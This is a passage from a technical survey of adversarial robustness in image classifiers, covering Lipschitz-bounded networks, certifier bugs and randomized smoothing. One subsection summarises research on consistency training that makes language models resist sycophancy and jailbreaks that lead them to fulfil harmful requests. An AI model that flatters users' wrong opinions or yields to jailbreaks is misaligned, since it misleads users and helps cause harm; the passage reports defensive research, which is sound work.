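| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
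| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The training figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes) exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance between images of different classes is more than twice the budget, so the permitted changes to these images never overlap.

Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can then score each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. At an unaltered image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score. This classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and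 robust to any change smaller than r, and it is also smooth, because its scores have a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image of every class and that the classes themselves are separated. Yang and colleagues could measure separation only between sampled images. They acknowledge this limit and point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model are not separated. Large distances between sampled images don't rule out the conflict, because a set of inputs sampled from that model would easily pass their test. Among 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak values each, the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while the attacker needs a budget of only 0.06.

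Their experiments are better evidence of where current methods fall short. They estimated the local Lipschitz constant around CIFAR-10 test images and measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD on training and test images.

| Training | Local Lipschitz estimate | Clean, test | Robust, test | Robust, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 29 | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
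| Local linearity | 95 | 91.4% | 22.1% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 26 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% |

The most robust networks were also the smoothest, but smoothness alone did not determine robustness. The input-gradient penalty gave nearly the same estimated smoothness as PGD training but only half the robust accuracy.

As in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, the PGD-trained network was much less robust on new images than on training images. Its clean accuracy also dropped, from 99.8% on training images to 83.5% on new ones. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from poor generalisation and tried to reduce it with dropout. For TRADES, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. It did not improve robust accuracy for PGD training.

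These results show that developers can sometimes improve both measures at once, but the best clean accuracy among the robust networks was still well below that of ordinarily trained networks. Anticipating part of the reply, Tsipras and colleagues wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists, networks may owe their high accuracy to patterns that an attacker can alter. Nobody has shown that the two measures must conflict for photographs at the usual budgets, or that a network can learn to avoid the conflict from the available data.

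*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) takes a more practical approach, combining the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a similar conflict when a model's surroundings change: accurate models often rely on shortcuts that fail in the new surroundings, but removing the shortcuts lowers accuracy in the old ones.

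### Consistency training of language models

Researchers still train image classifiers with penalties on changed predictions, and the best one-step method in Pan and Yao's 2026 comparison uses one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They trained models to respond to a prompt in the same way when it includes extra text that could influence the answer. This text may be a user's wrong opinion, which a sycophantic model agrees with, or a jailbreak, which leads the model to fulfil a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

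They compared two methods. In the first, which Chua and colleagues had introduced, the model answers the plain prompt, and the developer then trains it to give that answer to the altered prompt as well. The second matches the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It minimises the average of

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the text that ends both prompts, where h₀ comes from the model before this training. Irpan and colleagues first checked that the activations mattered. When they copied those from the plain prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, it avoided sycophancy 86% of the time instead of 49%.

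Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Both also made it less susceptible to jailbreaks, but training on the answers worked better. Because the model provides its own targets, developers don't need to write new answers whenever their guidelines change. But a wrong answer to the plain prompt becomes the target for the altered one.

Irpan and colleagues trace their approach to earlier work on consistent predictions for images. Their method resembles stability training more than TRADES, because the altered prompts come from a prepared set rather than from a search against the current model. An attacker who designs new prompts for the trained model may therefore find changes that the training did not cover.

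## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Penalties on gradients and predictions can make a network smoother near its training images, but they guarantee nothing about a new image. A developer who knows an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant can use the class scores alone to prove that a prediction is stable. The bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet were far too large for this, so later researchers designed networks to have a small bound.

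### The margin certificate

Suppose L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the class scores under the l2 norm, and an attacker changes an image by an l2 length of at most ε. The scores then change by a vector d of length at most Lε. The gap between the highest-scoring class y and another class j changes by d_y − d_j, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|d_y − d_j| ≤ √2 √(d_y² + d_j²) ≤ √2 Lε.

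The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the margin is M, the label cannot change while √2 Lε is less than M. The prediction is therefore safe against every l2 change shorter than

M / (√2 L).

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin of 1 has a safe distance of about 0.707. If the constant is 100 instead, the safe distance is about 0.007. Researchers often certify CIFAR-10 networks at an l2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.141. The first network's safe distance is well above that budget, while the second network would need a margin of about 20 to reach it.

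*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for any lp norm as 2^((1−p)/p) M/L, where L must be a bound under the same norm. All the certificates below use the l2 norm. On CIFAR-10, an l2 budget of 36/255 covers all l-infinity changes only up to about 0.65/255, so these scores are not comparable with the attack results at 8/255 in earlier sections.

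### Parseval networks

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which add a penalty for each weight matrix W to the training loss. Brau and colleagues write it as

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero when WᵀW = I. Every singular value of W is then 1, and the layer preserves the length of every vector. A square matrix with this property is called orthogonal.

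The penalty that Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 would only have pushed down each layer's largest singular value. The Parseval penalty also pushes up small singular values, which matters because the certificate depends on the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant, and a layer that shrinks most directions tends to shrink the margin too.

Cisse and colleagues reported that Parseval networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images and resisted FGSM better. This advantage shrank when both kinds of network were also trained on adversarial examples, and against larger perturbations adversarial training helped much more than the Parseval penalty did. FGSM is a single-step attack, so these results provide little evidence about robustness to multi-step attacks.

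The penalty also gives no strict bound. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Four steps change a singular value of 0.5 to about 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. However, keeping the matrix orthogonal would require repeating these steps after every weight update. Brau and colleagues explain that this takes too much computation, so training uses only a few steps and the weights end up only close to orthogonal.

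Small errors multiply across layers. If each of fifty layers stretches some direction by a factor of 1.05, their combined bound is about 11.5. A certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would then claim a safe distance more than eleven times larger than the bound supports. The developer can measure each layer after training and use the larger bound, but cannot choose the constant in advance.

### Training on the certificate

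A known Lipschitz constant is not enough to certify useful robustness if the margins are tiny. In 2018, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed Lipschitz-margin training, which subtracts √2 Lε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is therefore low only if the correct class's original score exceeds every other score by more than the margin needed for certification.

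For a model with two classes, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a target budget of 0.5, the amount to subtract is 0.707. If the correct class leads by 0.6, the ordinary loss is 0.44 and the adjusted loss is 0.75, because the lead is too small to certify. Multiplying all the scores by ten reduces the ordinary loss to 0.002 without moving the decision boundary. It also makes the constant ten times larger, so the adjusted loss rises to 1.37. The network can therefore no longer lower its loss by scaling up its scores, as it could with the input-gradient penalty.

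Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, added an extra class to the network's output. The score of this class is the highest competing score plus √2 Lε, so the extra class has the highest score whenever the margin is too small to certify the prediction. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes favours predictions that are both correct and certifiable. One forward pass certifies a whole batch of images.

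They also used a separate bound for each pair of classes. If w_y and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix for classes y and j, the gap between their scores can change no faster than ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the product of the earlier layers' bounds. Suppose the last layer has two rows, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The pairwise bound uses the length of their difference, 0.28, while the general formula uses √2 times the matrix's largest singular value, or 1.98. The pairwise bound therefore gives a safe distance seven times larger.

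### An orthogonal layer step by step

Instead of penalising weights that are not orthogonal, a developer can calculate orthogonal weights from an unrestricted matrix θ. One way to do this is the Cayley transform:

1. Start with any square matrix, such as θ with rows (0.3, 0.9) and (0.4, −0.2).
2. Subtract its transpose. The result, A = θ − θᵀ, has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).
3. Calculate W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which here has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).
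4. Use W as the layer's weight matrix.

The transpose of A is −A, so Wᵀ equals (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). These matrices commute, so WᵀW = I for any θ. Gradient descent can therefore update θ without constraints, and the layer stays orthogonal.

For the input (1, 2), this layer outputs (−1, 2). If an attacker changes the input to (1.3, 2.4), the output becomes (−1.14, 2.48). The input changes by (0.3, 0.4) and the output by (−0.14, 0.48), and both changes have a length of exactly 0.5.

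Dividing an ordinary matrix by its largest singular value also gives a bound of 1, but it can leave the other singular values very small. A matrix with singular values of 2 and 0.2 would end up with 1 and 0.1. Ten such layers in a row could shrink a useful difference between two images by a factor of ten billion.

Convolutional layers are harder to make orthogonal because they apply the same small filter at every position. A Fourier transform splits a convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, and the developer can make each matrix orthogonal. The layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse on every forward pass, including after training.

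### GroupSort and the choice of activation

A network of orthogonal layers also needs an activation function between its layers, since otherwise they would combine into a single linear map. ReLU, the function max(0, x), often reduces distances between points because it sets negative values to zero. In 2018, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each one. Sorting changes only the order of the numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. MinMax is GroupSort with groups of two.

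The absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, shows the difference between MinMax and ReLU. In a network with MinMax, the first layer can turn x into (x/√2, −x/√2), which MinMax sorts into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer then subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2 to give |x|. Both layers have a norm of 1. With ReLU instead, the middle values are |x|/√2 and 0 in some order, and a last layer of norm 1 that treats positive and negative inputs alike can output only |x|/2. Recovering |x| then requires the product of the layer norms to be 2.

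Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate any Lipschitz function without exceeding its constant. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses the l-infinity norm and does not carry over directly to the l2 norm used in certification. Murari and colleagues later showed that ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can also approximate every such function if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both results cover networks with a single output, and researchers do not yet have a general result for several outputs.

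A small Lipschitz constant does not in principle prevent a network from representing smooth functions. These theorems do not show that training will find a good approximation, or how large the network has to be.

### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion weights. Their network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and uses neither convolutions nor attention. Each block does the following:

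1. It adds a learned number to each position in the image, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels, the values stored at each position, by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. It multiplies by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and adds a constant to each channel.
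5. It replaces some of the resulting values with their absolute values.

The shifts let neighbouring positions exchange information while preserving the distances between inputs. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero value, either 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the value is −1, flips its sign. A filter that averages two neighbours does not preserve distances, because it turns an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 into zeros. Without the shifts, the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

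Absolute values, combined with orthogonal matrices, can sort a pair of numbers as MinMax does. For the pair (3, 5), an orthogonal matrix can produce the difference and sum, each divided by √2, which are −2/√2 and 8/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and multiplying by the transpose then gives (5, 3).

Hu and colleagues also avoided recalculating orthogonal weights from free ones on every pass. They update each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by exp(Δ), which is orthogonal whenever Δᵀ = −Δ. They approximate exp(Δ) with the first few terms of its series, such as I + Δ + ½Δ², because training steps in large networks are small. The approximation introduces small errors, so once per epoch they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

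The table compares certified accuracy at three l2 budgets for networks trained without generated images. BRONet is an earlier convolutional network by Lai and colleagues, and AOL uses layers that are approximately orthogonal but still have a strict Lipschitz bound.

| Dataset and network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
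| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

At about the same size, LipNeXt improves on BRONet by 0.6 points at the smallest budget and 3.4 points at the largest, with equal clean accuracy. AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Training on generated images raises the scores of both BRONet and LipNeXt.

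On ImageNet, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an l2 budget of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million weights, had 49.3% and 37.6%. A budget of 36/255 is very small for a large photograph, since spreading it evenly over 150,000 pixel values changes each by less than a tenth of one 8-bit step. A separate network that Hu and colleagues trained for a budget of 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet.

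### Choosing the constant with LiST

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is only a convention. Scaling the scores changes the constant without moving any decision boundary, but it also changes the cross-entropy loss and therefore what the network learns. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with different fixed constants. Their attack results use an l2 budget of 0.5, more than three times the budget for their certificates.

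| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack, l2 0.5 | Certified, l2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | – |
| PGD | 87.0% | 61.9% | – |
| Constant of 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| Constant of 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| Constant of 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| Constant of 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| Constant of 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
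| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

A constant of 4 was better than a constant of 1 on all three measures. With a constant of 1, the scores cannot differ by much, so even a correct prediction has a substantial cross-entropy loss. Training therefore keeps favouring larger margins on images that the network already classifies correctly, which can worsen its performance on harder images. With a very large constant, the loss becomes small long before the margins are large enough to certify.

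LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) chooses the constant by calibration. A calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. After each epoch, Chiron and colleagues find the number T such that dividing the network's scores by T would calibrate them on held-out images. They then divide the constant by T, which lowers it if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident.

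On CIFAR-10, starting Lipschitz constants between 0.01 and 10 all led to a final value of about 35. This value balances accuracy and robustness but does not maximise certified accuracy. A developer who wants more robustness can subtract an offset from the correct class's score, as in Lipschitz-margin training. The certified accuracy of 34.5% without an offset is somewhat uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper gives 25.8% for a network with a similar constant and almost the same clean accuracy.

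PGD training and LiST can be compared directly in the attack column. The PGD-trained network was about nine points more accurate under attack than LiST with an offset of 3, and about ten points more accurate on clean images, but it has no certificate.

The margin certificate also extends to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Massena and colleagues calculate a safe distance for each pixel and sort the pixels from least to most robust. An attacker with a budget of ε can change a group of labels only if the sum of their squared safe distances is at most ε². If four pixels have safe distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change at most two labels, because the two smallest squared distances add up to 0.05, which is below the limit of 0.09, but including the third raises the sum to 0.14. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, computing the certificate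 takes less than a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster than computing one based on random noise.

### Whether the bounds are too loose

Multiplying the layers' bounds can still greatly overstate how fast a network's scores change. With a constant of 128, Chiron and colleagues could certify only 0.8% of test images at a budget of 0.141, but AutoAttack failed on 32.8% even at the larger budget of 0.5. Unless AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples, most of the robust images had no certificate.

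Orthogonal layers remove one source of this gap because they do not stretch their inputs in any direction. The product of their bounds therefore stays at 1, whereas in the earlier example of two layers that cancel each other, the product was 100 even though the network's output equalled its input. Activations can still reduce distances, and the certificate still assumes that an attacker can produce the worst combination of score changes at every image.

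Including the Lipschitz bound in the training loss also makes the bound tighter where certification depends on it. Tobler and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with Leino and colleagues' method and certified 95.74% of predictions at an l2 budget of 0.3. Several attacks together showed that at most 97.46% were stable, so at most 1.72% of predictions were stable but not certified. MNIST is an easy dataset, so the gap may be larger on harder tasks.

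Leino and colleagues proved that using one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space does not, in theory, limit what their method can achieve, even though it seems wasteful when a network is steep in only a few places. If the classes are far enough apart, a classifier can be accurate and robust without being steep anywhere. They left open whether better bounds or training methods would bring real networks closer to this combination of accuracy and robustness.

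### Whether smooth networks have to be larger

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke gave a theoretical reason why robust networks might need many more weights than ordinary ones. They considered n training examples with d input values each and labels that contain some noise. Under certain assumptions about the data and the model, a model with p weights that fits the labels more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

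√(nd / p).

About n weights can be enough to fit n training examples of d values each, but a Lipschitz constant near 1 requires about nd weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values, so nd is about 154 million. By the formula √(nd/p), where p is the number of weights, a network with 1.5 million weights that fits the noise would have a constant of at least about 10.

These numbers are only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out constant factors and real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The theorem applies only to networks that fit the noise in the labels, so a small network can still be smooth if it fits the training data less closely. A large number of weights does not by itself make a network smooth, since ordinary large networks are easy to attack.

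The LipNeXt results partly agree with the prediction. On 400 ImageNet classes and at an l2 budget of 1, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, the larger network did better on clean images and at the smallest budget, but slightly worse at budgets of 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline in certified accuracy at larger sizes to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Schmidt and colleagues' result suggests that more training data would help, but under Bubeck and Sellke's formula, more data also requires a larger network.

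### Attention layers

The margin certificate does not work for standard transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and calculates how much each one influences every other by multiplying the two together. The size of one token therefore determines how sensitive the output is to changes in another.

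If a dot-product self-attention layer has all its weights equal to 1 and receives three single-number tokens, t, a and −a, its output for the first token is an average of the three, weighted in proportion to exp(t²), exp(ta) and exp(−ta). At t = 0, the output changes at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3 as t changes. The rate is 1 when a is 1, 67 when a is 10, and about 6,667 when a is 100. Because the rate grows without limit as a increases, no single Lipschitz constant holds for every input.

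Limiting the size of the tokens would give a finite but possibly very large constant. Researchers have also replaced the product with a scaled measure of the angle between tokens or with their negative squared distance, though the bound for the distance version gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows other parts of modern architectures but replaces attention with shifts.

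### Errors in the certifier

A certificate can be wrong if the program that calculates it has a bug. Tobler and colleagues found two bugs in the certifier that Leino and colleagues had released. To exploit the first, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This leaves the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but the program calculated a far smaller constant and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified images.

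The second bug made the program certify, at any budget, any prediction in which all the class scores were equal. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such scores. Because of limited numerical precision, the program could also calculate a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with very small weights.

The method itself also had a flaw. The program estimated the largest singular value of each layer's matrix M by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by MᵀM and measures how much M stretches the result. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified distance too large. For example, a matrix that doubles a vector's first entry and leaves the second unchanged has a largest singular value of 2, but starting from (0.1, 1) gives successive estimates of 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98.

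Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above. At each step, it replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, calculates the Frobenius norm of the result, and takes the square root of that norm once for every step so far. For the same matrix, the results are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about code, and proved that it never certifies an unstable prediction if the network runs in exact arithmetic.

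This extra safety reduced certified accuracy only slightly. On a CIFAR-10 network with fully connected layers, the verified program gave a certified accuracy of 35.95% for l2 perturbations of up to 0.141, 0.22 percentage points less than the unverified one. However, the network's clean accuracy was only 57.7%, and calculating its bounds took hours.

Real networks usually round each result to about seven significant digits instead of computing exactly. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) showed that this rounding can invalidate even the verified program's certificates. For copies of its MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that used ordinary rounding, Murray found false certificates only at tiny budgets, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual budgets.

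An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect from the class scores. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the certificates stay the same. But near one million, the computer can store numbers only in steps of 0.0625, so it loses much of the detail in the original values. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of its predictions at an l2 budget of 0.3. At least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

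A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can make the output jump no matter how close two inputs are. Murray instead calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the budget, and requires the margin to exceed this amount as well as the usual limit. The new check rejected every certificate that his search had shown to be false. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the lost accuracy.

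Murray tested the check on fully connected networks that use 32-bit numbers. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training and certification.

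## Randomized smoothing

Training with Gaussian noise makes a network only moderately harder to attack and proves nothing about any single prediction. Randomized smoothing also adds noise when the finished network makes a prediction, which makes a guarantee possible. The developer makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one with an ordinary network, the base classifier, and returns the most common label. If f is the base classifier, the smoothed classifier is

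g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + z) = c ),

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value.

An attacker can fool the base classifier by finding a single point that it mislabels. To change the smoothed classifier's answer, the attacker has to perturb the input enough that another label becomes the most common among its noisy copies. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of those copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

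### Certificates from differential privacy

Researchers first tried voting over noisy copies without proving that it worked. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof. Differential privacy is a way of computing results from a database without revealing any one person's record. It adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. The paper treats an image as the database and its pixel values as the records.

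Their certificate uses two constants, β and γ, with β at most 1. A prediction is safe against every l2 change up to

L = σβ / √(2 log(1.25/γ))

if the top label's average score is greater than e^(2β) times the runner-up's score plus (1 + e^β)γ. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the two scores are 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, the top score has to exceed 0.40, which it does, so the prediction is safe up to a distance of about 0.10. The best choice of constants raises this to about 0.20.

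Developers can also add the noise inside the network, provided they limit how much the earlier layers can amplify a change to the input. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small autoencoder with a noisy layer, placed it in front of a pretrained Inception v3, and fine-tuned the classifier briefly. The combined network had a certified accuracy of 60% at an l2 budget of 0.1, and its clean accuracy was 8.5 percentage points below the original network's. To their knowledge, no earlier certified defence had worked on a network and dataset of this size.

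### The radius formula

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced this bound with the largest one that the vote shares alone can support. If the winning label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. This is more than three times the distance from the earlier bound.

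With two classes, the proof has three steps:

1. Fix a change δ. The smoothed prediction survives if the label still wins more than half of the votes at x + δ, but all that is known about the base classifier is its vote share p_A at x.
2. Find the base classifier with this share at x whose share falls most at x + δ. It should make its errors where moving the cloud raises the density of noisy copies by the largest factor, which is as far as possible in the direction of δ. The worst case is therefore a linear classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
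3. Calculate the vote share of this worst classifier at x + δ, which is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves the label with at least 75% of the votes, but a change of length 0.7 could reduce its share to 45%.

Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance from an image to the nearest error of a linear model is the same expression as the certificate, with μ = 1 − p_A. For a linear base classifier, smoothing changes no predictions and the certificate gives the exact distance to the boundary. A linear base classifier is the worst case for a given p_A, so the smoothed version of any other base classifier is robust to at least the same distance.

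Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, although a particular classifier can be robust well beyond its certified radius. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and outputs B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else, and σ is 1. At zero, A gets about 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is only 0.1. Moving the input in either direction increases A's share, so the smoothed prediction never changes.

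### A Lipschitz bound from the noise

The vote share for a class changes smoothly with the input, even where the base classifier's label changes abruptly. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the vote share's Lipschitz constant is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, for any base classifier. With σ = 0.5, the noise distributions around two inputs 0.1 apart overlap by about 92%, so a class's vote share can differ between them by at most about eight percentage points.

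The second, sharper result is that applying Φ⁻¹ to a vote share gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The radius formula follows directly. The share itself can therefore change at a rate of at most about 0.4/σ, half the first bound, and can approach that rate only near 50%. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.8 per unit of distance at a share of 50% and 0.35 at 90%. In the earlier example, a constant limit of 0.8 would certify a radius of only 0.50, while the sharper result gives the full 0.64.

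Randomized smoothing works with a base classifier of any depth and architecture, including one with attention layers that have no finite Lipschitz constant. By contrast, bounding a network's Lipschitz constant requires the developer to control every layer.

### Certifying one image

Nobody can calculate the vote probabilities of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

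1. Train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the test image and take the most common label as a guess.
3. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get this label.
4. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p_A that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
5. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

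The last step assumes that all remaining votes go to one runner-up. This is cautious, but Cohen and colleagues found that it was usually close to the truth.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies get label A. The lower bound on p_A is about 0.897, so the certified radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be 0.9. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the bound would be about 0.867 and the radius about 0.56.

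Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Doubling this maximum would take hundreds of trillions of copies. A developer who wants to certify larger changes therefore has to use more noise.

### Noise in training and at prediction

The certificate comes entirely from the noise at prediction time and holds however the developer trained the base classifier. Training with noise teaches the base classifier to recognise noisy images, so that the correct label wins by a large majority. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy was close to zero.

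Ordinary training does not include images like the noisy copies that a network must classify in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has an l2 length of about 194, around 100 times the largest radius that the procedure can certify at this noise level. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial change.

They also justified training with the usual cross-entropy loss. By Jensen's inequality, if the average loss over noisy copies of an image is 0.105, the average probability of the correct label is at least e^(−0.105), or 0.90. A low loss therefore guarantees a high average probability, which approximates the vote share. The aim here is accuracy on noisy images, whereas earlier work valued noise for flattening the network, as a penalty on its Jacobian does.

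In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues kept the prediction noise at 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was highest when the two matched, and training with too little noise seemed to lower it more than training with too much.

Their main experiments used matching noise levels. On ImageNet, the base classifier was a 50-layer residual network, and they certified 500 test images.

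| ImageNet, noise σ | Clean | l2 0.5 | l2 1.0 | l2 2.0 | l2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, they used a 110-layer residual network and certified all 10,000 test images.

| CIFAR-10, noise σ | Clean | l2 0.25 | l2 0.5 | l2 1.0 | l2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
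| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros arise because a finite number of noise samples limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.95, however robust the classifier is. More noise raises this limit but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy on ImageNet falls from 67% to 44%. The developer has to choose the noise level before training.

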